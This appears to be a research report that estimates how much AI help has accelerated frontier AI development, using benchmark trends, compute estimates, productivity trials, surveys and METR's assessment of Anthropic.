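Outsiders can't see who proposed a change to a laboratory's training recipe. But they can see benchmark scores and release dates, and they can sometimes estimate training compute. The top-down method starts from this public information and works back to AI's contribution in four steps:

1. Collect capability scores by release date, and keep the models that set a new record.
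2. Test whether the record began to rise faster at some point.
3. Subtract the part of the rise that growth in training compute explains.
4. Ask how much of the remainder AI could have caused.

The data for the first step are good, but they get worse with each step after it.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines met. In the best fit, they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

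Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used tests that penalise the more complicated model. These moderately favoured two lines, with a Bayes factor of 5.7. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. It draws on much the same benchmark scores, so this is not independent confirmation.

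Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures of capability, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and a separate line to all other models. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

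Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, later than the entire 90% interval for the date of the break. The fitting method can explain this mismatch. When reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the other one. A fit that requires the two lines to meet can't show that jump, so it places the break earlier. Epoch AI's two separate trends, if extended, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. The estimated break date of April 2024 is therefore a poor guide to when laboratories changed their methods.

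Agents took on much more research work in 2026, so their effect might appear as a second bend. The public index shows none up to June 2026, when a model last set a record in this data. But a modest speed-up would be hard to see. In early June, the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction band was about 5 points above the trend, a gap that widens by about 2.6 points a year as the forecast extends. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the record would pass that edge in about five months. If AI made progress only 20% faster, the record would gain an extra 2.8 points a year, barely more than the gap widens, and could stay inside the band for many years.

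*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested detection on simulated data. With moderate noise, the method noticed a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that contained no acceleration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has really doubled, and the method always notices when it has. An alarm then raises the chance only to

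0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that progress has accelerated, let alone why.

### Estimating training compute

Good estimates of training compute depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI reported that training its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's peak speed, assumed that the run achieved 30% of that speed, and added 10% for post-training, which gave an estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 operations.

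Epoch AI had to estimate the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 from the previous model and a launch slide, and arrived at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The same table has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, the models that began the faster trend. Cunningham and colleagues call compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain and ask laboratories to publish the real figures. Outsiders have only guesses about the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026.

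The alternative is to extend the older trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. It is unknown whether this rate still held in 2026.

The third step also requires an estimate of how many points extra compute adds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured this within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Converted to the ECI scale, the average gain is 2.8 points per doubling of compute, with a range of 2.0 to 3.3 across the three families. Cunningham and colleagues use 0.065 points for each 1% of extra effective compute, which comes to 4.5 points per doubling.

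### A worked example

This example applies the method to the reasoning-model trend. The middle column uses central values, and the outer columns combine the values that make AI's share smallest and largest.

| | Smallest share | Central | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the ECI, points a year | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Growth of training compute a year | 5-fold | 4.1-fold | 3-fold |
| Points per doubling of compute | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
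| Points a year due to compute | 10.4 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Remainder, points a year | 2.6 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Remainder as a share of the rise | 20% | 59% | 79% |
| Speed-up of research due to AI | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Points a year due to AI | 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| AI's share of the rise | 2% | 10% | 39% |

The range of 13 to 15 points comes from the scatter of the 13 record-setting models around the trend. The range for compute growth is an assumption. In the central case, compute grows by 2.04 doublings a year, which accounts for 5.7 of the 14 points. If AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, then the remainder would have been smaller without it:

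points due to AI = 8.3 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 1.4

The speed-up due to AI can't be estimated from the trends alone. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd starts from an estimate that AI makes researchers at Anthropic 1.6 times as productive. After allowing for research's other needs, especially compute, he concludes that overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. The upper value of 2 is the most that Anthropic said overall progress could speed up, even if its staff were right about their fourfold gain in output. The lower value of 1.1 is an assumption.

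Todd's factor of 1.2 describes AI progress as a whole. If that includes progress due to growing compute, AI's share is 1 − 1/1.2, or 17%, and the calculation doesn't use the benchmark trend. The top-down method therefore mainly sets a ceiling, because the remainder is the most that better research and data can explain, and even this ceiling ranges from 20% to 79%.

All these shares cover AI's help with research as a whole, not just recipe search.

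### Past gains that depended on scale

In the central case, the remainder is equivalent to methods improving 7.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6-fold. Its range is wide, from 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because estimates of compute's contribution differ across the three Llama families. Its estimate for 2025 is higher than most older ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period.

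Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. At small scale, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Multiplying the gains from the separate changes gave 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. A laboratory that multiplies the gains from its agents' individual discoveries could overstate the total in the same way.

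Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as models get larger. The biggest of these was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the compute used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data. The largest models in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. It also differs from the older estimate by a factor of 6.5, a gap that better data might partly explain.

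If scale matters this much, the third step subtracts too little. If a laboratory stopped all research but kept buying processors, its transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs would still grow every year. Measuring against LSTMs would therefore show algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of increasingly large transformers, the measured efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM and does not grow when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

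The worked example avoids this error because its figure for the value of compute comes from Llama models, which are transformers. But the same error could arise with newer methods. If reinforcement learning improves larger models more than smaller ones, the remainder includes gains that came from buying compute, and AI's maximum share is lower than the one in the table.

### Other causes of faster progress

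Reinforcement learning itself may have caused a temporary speed-up. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that laboratories are scaling up compute-intensive methods from a very low starting point. Suppose a laboratory spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute would only double its total training compute, but a third would multiply that doubled total by 5.5. The gains from the first two increases would look like a fast new trend, but the laboratory couldn't sustain it for long.

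Developers can also buy better data, such as problems written by experts. This improves models without more compute or any help from AI, and the top-down method counts the improvement as part of the remainder. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of data. In the work they cite, most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, but one newer dataset was claimed to give a 10-fold gain.

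Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If AI makes each researcher 1.6 times as productive, as Todd assumes, it adds less research labour than a single year of hiring did. Not all the new staff were researchers, but anyone who ignores hiring when interpreting a trend will credit AI with some of their work.

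In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so its training compute leaves out much of what produced its abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore excludes distilled models when it estimates algorithmic progress, but outsiders can't always tell which models are distilled. For example, Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, which came out a month later. At 2.8 points per doubling of compute, Grok 4 should have scored 19 points higher if the two training recipes were equally good, but it scored only 6 points higher. gpt-oss-120b may have been distilled, or it may have had a better recipe.

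An index's trend also depends on which tests it includes. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's April report consist largely of mathematics and programming, where laboratories can check answers automatically and have trained their models heavily. In the data from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their general score predicts and worse on one that involves images. A laboratory that trains its models for the kinds of task in an index can therefore raise their scores faster than they improve at other work.

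When most tests become too easy, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to rely on a few hard ones, and its estimates for the best models become less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The size of a point also depends on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and warns that the acceleration of 2024 could be an artefact shared by several measures. If so, agreement between the ECI and METR's measure of task length is weaker evidence than it looks.

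A finished model can also score higher by computing for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer. Five of the 13 record-setting models on the reasoning trend are OpenAI's "Pro" models, which generally spend more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, which was released on the same day. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the current pace, and it may have involved no change in the training recipe.

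Finally, laboratories don't release every strong model. If they hold back their best ones, the public trend will look too slow, and a late release will look like a sudden jump. According to Globaia, a website that summarised METR's November assessment of Anthropic, METR's figure for the company's acceleration was higher than Anthropic's, mainly because METR's included newer unreleased models.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

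Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the AECI, the company's own version of the capability index, the new model was about six months ahead of Opus 4.6. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend started at Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it started at Opus 4.6. Because the estimate changes this much with the start date, it depends heavily on one model.

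Epoch AI's September data don't include a score for Mythos Preview. Todd cites an outside conversion of Anthropic's figures that puts it at about 161 on the public ECI, though he has heard that this may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend was at 159.5 on the day of the announcement, with a 90% band from about 157 to 164, so Mythos Preview was well within the normal range.

The two readings fit together if you look at where Anthropic started. Opus 4.6 had scored 155.0, when the trend was at 157.1. The jump of 6 points therefore has three parts:

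- 2.4 points are what the record normally gains in two months.
- 2.2 points closed Anthropic's gap to the trend.
- 1.5 points took it above the trend.

Anthropic made about five months of progress in two months, but the field as a whole was only slightly ahead of the trend. As Todd points out, Anthropic may have been catching up with the rest of the field.

Todd considers three other explanations. One is an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large, though price is weak evidence of size. If training compute also rose fivefold, that alone would add 6.5 points at 2.8 points per doubling, slightly more than the whole jump. Another is that AI has begun to learn general skills for long tasks, which would keep progress on such tasks accelerating.

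The last possible explanation is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. To produce the jump, AI would have had to speed up their progress to about 2.5 times the normal pace. Todd's estimate is 1.2 times, which would have added only about half a point in two months. Even that is probably too high, because his estimate is for the help that Mythos Preview gives, and its developers had to work mostly with earlier models. Anthropic also interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The details are secret, so outsiders can't check this.

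Todd thought catching up and extra compute were the most plausible explanations, and suggested watching whether the next big releases were also above trend. Most were not. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both about 2 points below it. GPT-5.5 Pro had been 1.6 points above it in April. These results are evidence against a lasting acceleration among released models, but they don't show how fast the labs' unreleased models were improving.

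### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The best way to separate AI's effect from the other causes is to compare groups that share those causes but use AI to different degrees. For example, a laboratory could compare teams that adopted agents early with similar teams that adopted them late:

effect of AI = rise in the pace of heavy users − rise in the pace of light users

Suppose two groups of teams each improved their part of the training recipe by 10% a year. After the first group adopts agents, its pace rises to 15%, while the second group's pace rises to 12% because both groups have more compute. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between 15% and 12%, or 3 percentage points. This comparison works only if the two groups would have improved at the same pace without agents. It also requires records of each team's AI use and experiment compute, and a common measure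 of gains. If the second group copies the first group's discoveries, the estimate will be too low.

Comparing whole companies is much harder. From R1 in January 2025 to the updated V4 Pro in August 2026, DeepSeek's models gained about 10 ECI points a year, while the record score rose by 14 a year. DeepSeek could have had less compute, had less help from AI, or trained its models for different things. There are also only a few frontier laboratories to compare. Neither Epoch AI's trend studies nor Todd's analysis compares heavy and light users of AI.

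A second design compares when laboratories adopted AI tools with when their models improved. If agents caused the improvement, laboratories that adopted them earlier should have accelerated earlier. The comparison has to allow for a delay, because laboratories need time to test an idea, build it into a training run and release the model. If this takes six months, most of the benefit from the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI used in August 2026 won't appear in public scores until early 2027. Release dates are too imprecise for this comparison, so researchers would need to know when each team began to rely on agents and when developers settled each model's recipe.

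Todd's argument about Mythos Preview is an informal version of the timing comparison, as is Popst's observation that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. Popst doubts that AI sped up anyone at a laboratory before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. His date for when AI began to help is his own impression, and automated numerical search was in use long before then. But agents are unlikely to have caused most of a speed-up that began in 2024.

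Popst's point also works as a placebo test, in which researchers run the same test for acceleration on many dates when AI assistance can't have made much difference. If these placebo dates often show speed-ups as large as the one after agents arrived, the later speed-up is weak evidence that agents had an effect. The 2024 break is already one large placebo result, because the pace nearly doubled without useful coding agents.

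A systematic placebo test would need a longer series. With 20 independent placebo dates, the estimate for the real date would have only a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first by luck if there were no effect. Epoch AI's original analysis had 17 record-setting models over four years, so neighbouring dates would use almost the same data and wouldn't be independent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by simulating artificial histories, but these include only the kinds of noise built into the simulation. Real histories also contain new training methods, hiring and sudden purchases of compute. A laboratory could do better with its internal scores, because they cover many more models, including unreleased ones, and it can match them to the compute each model used.

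## What can tasks, surveys and experiments reveal?

The bottom-up method starts from researchers' work instead of benchmark scores. An outsider divides the work into tasks, measures how much AI speeds up each one, and weights the results by the time each task used to take:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Here w is a task's share of the working time before AI, and s is the factor by which AI speeds it up. Amdahl's law is the version with two tasks.

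### Adding up the tasks

In this invented example, tasks that took 60% of a researcher's week become ten times faster, and the rest stay the same.

| Task | Hours before | Speed-up | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Launching and monitoring runs | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Choosing experiments | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Interpreting results | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | | 18.4 |

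The overall speed-up is 40/18.4, or about 2.2. Even if the first two tasks took no time, the other 16 hours would limit it to 2.5.

This calculation assumes that the tasks follow one another. In a laboratory, different people and machines work on different stages at the same time, and the slowest stage limits how much gets done. Suppose a team can prepare 10 experiments a week, run 12 and analyse 15. If agents let it prepare 100, it still completes only 12, a gain of 20%. Checking new methods may be one such limiting stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model.

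The speed-ups are harder to find than the hours. Laboratories publish success rates, but an agent's failures also take up people's time. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a person redoes the failed tasks, and checking takes a share c of the time the task would take by hand, then

speed-up = 1 / (c + 1 − p)

OpenAI's agents succeed at 35% of the training runs they launch. If checking takes a sixth of the original time, the work goes about 1.2 times as fast. If checking takes more than 35% of that time, the agent slows the work down.

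People also change what they do when some tasks become cheap. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions one way this happens, in which people use agents to take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing the old ones sooner. METR (2026) therefore separates three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks compares how long the earlier mix of work takes without and with AI.
- Uplift in value compares how much the work is worth.
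- Uplift on new tasks compares how long the current mix of work takes without and with AI.

If people divide their time sensibly, uplift in value lies between the other two. Suppose the researcher in the table keeps spending 24 hours a week on the faster tasks and gets ten times as much of them done. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 256 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 6.4. Uplift on old tasks is still 2.2. If the value of the work is

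value = (amount of faster work)^0.6 × (amount of other work)^0.4

then uplift in value is 10^0.6, or about 4. It would be closer to 2.2 if extra code were of little use without more ideas to test.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it cheap. In recipe search, an example might be a thousand extra learning-rate trials that nobody would have paid an engineer to set up. Measuring the agent's contribution by the hours an engineer would have needed for those trials would greatly overstate it.

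Another error comes from applying a speed-up to too many tasks. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) found that the Claude chatbot cut the time for the tasks people gave it by 80%. They applied this to whole categories of work and estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, because people tend to give Claude the tasks in each category that it does best. Similarly, an agent that launches routine training runs quickly may not help with an unusual one.

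Research also depends on compute, so a laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do. In a METR note about Anthropic, Thomas Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, the 2.2 in the example becomes about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is that coding agents alone make its researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which would speed up the company's research about 1.7 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. He started from the eightfold rise in merged code, but AI may write longer code for the same task. In an earlier METR trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

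### Trials with and without AI

Randomised trials can directly measure how much AI speeds up a task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

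The programmers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had defined the tasks before random assignment, so they could not create an apparent gain by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The trial used tools from early 2025, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so its slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between what participants believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

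METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. If AI makes half of someone's tasks ten times faster and doesn't affect the other half, the trial will show no speed-up if that person submits only the unaffected tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how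 long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one.

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from choosing only tasks that suit them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

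This pilot is closer to AI development than the earlier trials. But it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI. It also doesn't test recipe search, because a faster script doesn't change what the model being trained learns. To study recipe search, METR could ask participants to lower a model's loss with a fixed amount of training compute.

### Asking the people who use AI

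Surveys can cover work that nobody has studied in a trial. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

The difference is what you would expect if people take on Cadillac tasks. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That gives a speed-up of

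0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

even if the website hardly matters.

METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower answers. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated the increase in value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so those who did may have unusual views or use AI unusually often.

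An individual's gain also differs from a company's. Infobae reports that METR gave this as one reason for treating Anthropic's informal staff polls, in which staff estimated gains of up to 12 times, as very weak evidence. For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. Managers and researchers may judge this better than the colleagues themselves, but they would still be estimating what would have happened without AI.

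### From written code to finished software

Records of actual work don't depend on people's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to double the number of merged pull requests (approved changes to shared code) per engineer within a year.

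In a study by He and colleagues, the average developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests a month by April 2026 as in early 2025. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18, though they think these figures understate an effect that grows with use.

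The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller requests. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many requests, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. Reverted changes did not become more common, which is some evidence that quality held up. The study doesn't measure how much the extra code accomplished.

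*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further towards a finished product. It studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own.

| Output | Level after adopting AI tools |
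|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage towards a release. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen overall but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. With equal weights in the CES formula, this elasticity would limit the gain at one stage to 26%, even with unlimited help from AI.

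Developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, rather than being assigned them at random, and may have adopted them just as they were starting a busy project. Releasing an app also differs from training a model. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to infer faster AI progress from the amount of code a laboratory writes.

Recipe search has a similar gap between activity and results. Suppose the effects of possible changes to a recipe follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the laboratory keeps the best change it tests. The best of 20 changes is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 200 is 2.75 above. Ten times as many trials therefore give only about 1.5 times the gain. An agent that proposes better changes could produce a larger gain, but counting trials would not reveal it.

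### Measuring recipe search on open models

None of these studies measured recipe search, but outsiders could do so on fully open models such as Olmo 3. An experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose a published recipe and a search budget, such as 1,000 GPU-hours.
2. Give the same budget to a team of human experts without agents, a numerical search program and an agent. Deduct the cost of running the agent's language model from its budget, and record how many hours people spend on each search.
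3. Freeze the recipe that each search produces. Train models of several sizes with each of them and with the original, repeating every run with different random numbers.
4. Measure the loss of all the models on the same text, which none of the searches has used.
5. Convert the differences in loss into compute.

The equal budgets separate what the agent adds from what any search would achieve. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend reporting human results alongside AI results when both are available.

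A university could afford the experiment. Training four recipes three times at each of four sizes (125 million, 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters) would take about 1,300 GPU-hours at the speeds assumed in the earlier worked example. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $2,700, plus $6,000 for the three searches. Training each recipe once at 8 billion parameters would add 21,000 GPU-hours, or about $42,000.

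For the last step, assume that the loss L falls with training compute C according to

L = E + k × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent α determines how quickly it falls, and k is a constant. If the original recipe reaches a loss of L0 and the new one reaches L1 with the same compute, the original would need m times as much compute to reach L1:

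m = ((L0 − E) / (L1 − E))^(1/α)

This m is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose E is 1.00 and the new recipe lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.485. The reducible loss falls from 1.500 to 1.485, a cut of 1%. If α is 0.05, then

m = (1 / 0.99)^20 = 1.22

so the improvement is worth about 22% more compute. With an α of 0.10, the same cut would be worth only 11%.

Researchers have to estimate E and α together, from the same training runs. Several pairs can fit the runs about equally well, and they give similar answers. For example, an E of 1.70 with an α of 0.094 also makes the improvement worth 22%. But combining that E with an α of 0.05 from another study would give 46%.

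In this example, a random difference of 0.0075 between two runs changes the result by about 11%, so each recipe needs more than one run.

Suppose the human team improves on the original recipe by a factor of 1.08, the numerical search by 1.20 and the agent by 1.26. The agent's advantage over the numerical search is then 1.26/1.20, or 1.05. For a laboratory that already uses numerical search, 5% is a better estimate of the agent's contribution than 26%.

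Training models of several sizes shows whether the agent's gain persists as models grow. If it falls from 1.26 at 125 million parameters to 1.05 at 1 billion, it may disappear at frontier scale. Small tests can also miss changes that help mainly at larger scale, such as the switch to transformers.

An experiment like this could show how much a public agent adds to a known recipe under fair conditions, but not what happened inside a frontier laboratory, which may have a better agent and certainly starts from a different recipe. The agent's training data may also describe a later improvement to the open recipe, in which case the agent would be reproducing a known method rather than finding one. The loss formula covers only pretraining. For reinforcement learning, researchers would need a measure such as the success rate on new problems, and a separate curve showing how that rate rises with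 compute.

### Indirect traces

Outsiders can also look for signs of AI assistance in public code repositories, because coding agents often leave a credit when they change code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, searched for such traces in more than 2,000 open-source projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. They found none in pull requests from early 2024, but by mid-2026 17% of pull requests had them.

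The true share is higher, because people can use AI without leaving a trace. From early 2024 to mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%, or 202% among those with traceable AI use. The small difference suggests that many of the others were using AI too, or that something besides AI contributed to the increase.

If an AI agent is credited on a change to an open model's training file, the credit could establish that the agent helped write the change, and outsiders could then test how much the change improves training. The credit wouldn't show who had the idea, and an agent may have helped even where none is credited. Closed laboratories don't publish their training code.

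Unusual hyperparameter values are weaker evidence. A learning rate of 0.000437 looks more like a program's output than a person's choice, but numerical search produces such values too. Agents may also make values look more human, as the language model did when it rounded batch sizes to powers of two in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues. Some odd-looking values are ordinary choices, such as DeepSeek's batch of 75.5 million tokens, which is almost exactly 72 × 2^20, a convenient size for computers. At most, an unusual value suggests that a developer used some kind of automated search, and a round value doesn't rule that out.

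Spending figures can put an upper limit on the number of large experiments a company ran. A company that spends $100 million on experiments could pay for about 36 runs as large as the main run of Olmo 3, so it can't have tried hundreds of settings at that size. But outsiders rarely know the total, and it doesn't show whether people or agents designed the experiments.

Spending on agents can also rise for several reasons, including higher prices. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use rose from about $150 in early July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he was right and that model cost more per token, part of the increase came from the higher price rather than from more work.

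Job advertisements could show that a laboratory is building tools for automated research, but not that the tools work. If a laboratory hired fewer research engineers while running more experiments, agents might be replacing some engineers, but the laboratory might also have bought more processors or moved staff from other teams. Headcount is more useful for correcting estimates of AI's effect.

Interviews are the most informative of these traces because they can cover individual ideas. OpenAI's interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra are the only public evidence that an agent helped with an important pretraining idea at a frontier laboratory. Such interviews would be more reliable if the interviewer asked about a specific change soon after it was made, checked the answer against the agent's logs, and asked what the team would have tried next without the agent. Internal access doesn't remove all doubt,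 however. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. An interview backed by logs could establish who proposed a change to the recipe, but measuring how much the change improved the model would still require a training run without it.

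## What did outside evaluators find inside Anthropic?

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week assessment inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR had data that outsiders lack, including the scores of unreleased models and the compute used for training. But its estimate covers all of AI's help with research and development, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it.

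### What METR could see

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
- past figures on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on how efficiently Anthropic used its chips and data
- the training compute used in many areas
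- headcount, and records that credit progress to particular employees
- the amount of code that staff produced, and spending on agents over time
- staff surveys, and internal documents on research that agents had done autonomously

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews covered a wide range of topics fixed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

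Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff often, collected data for them and did some of the analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but it also made METR rely partly on the company it was assessing. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so Anthropic's choice of what to share could have affected the conclusions.

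METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and says it did so mainly to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

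### Twice the earlier pace

METR estimates from benchmark scores that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the AECI, the company's own capability index, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR's staff judge that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It is reasonable for this range to be wider than the first, because the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things.

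METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on models that the public can't use. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Anthropic had earlier published lower estimates in its system cards, at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes the newer models.

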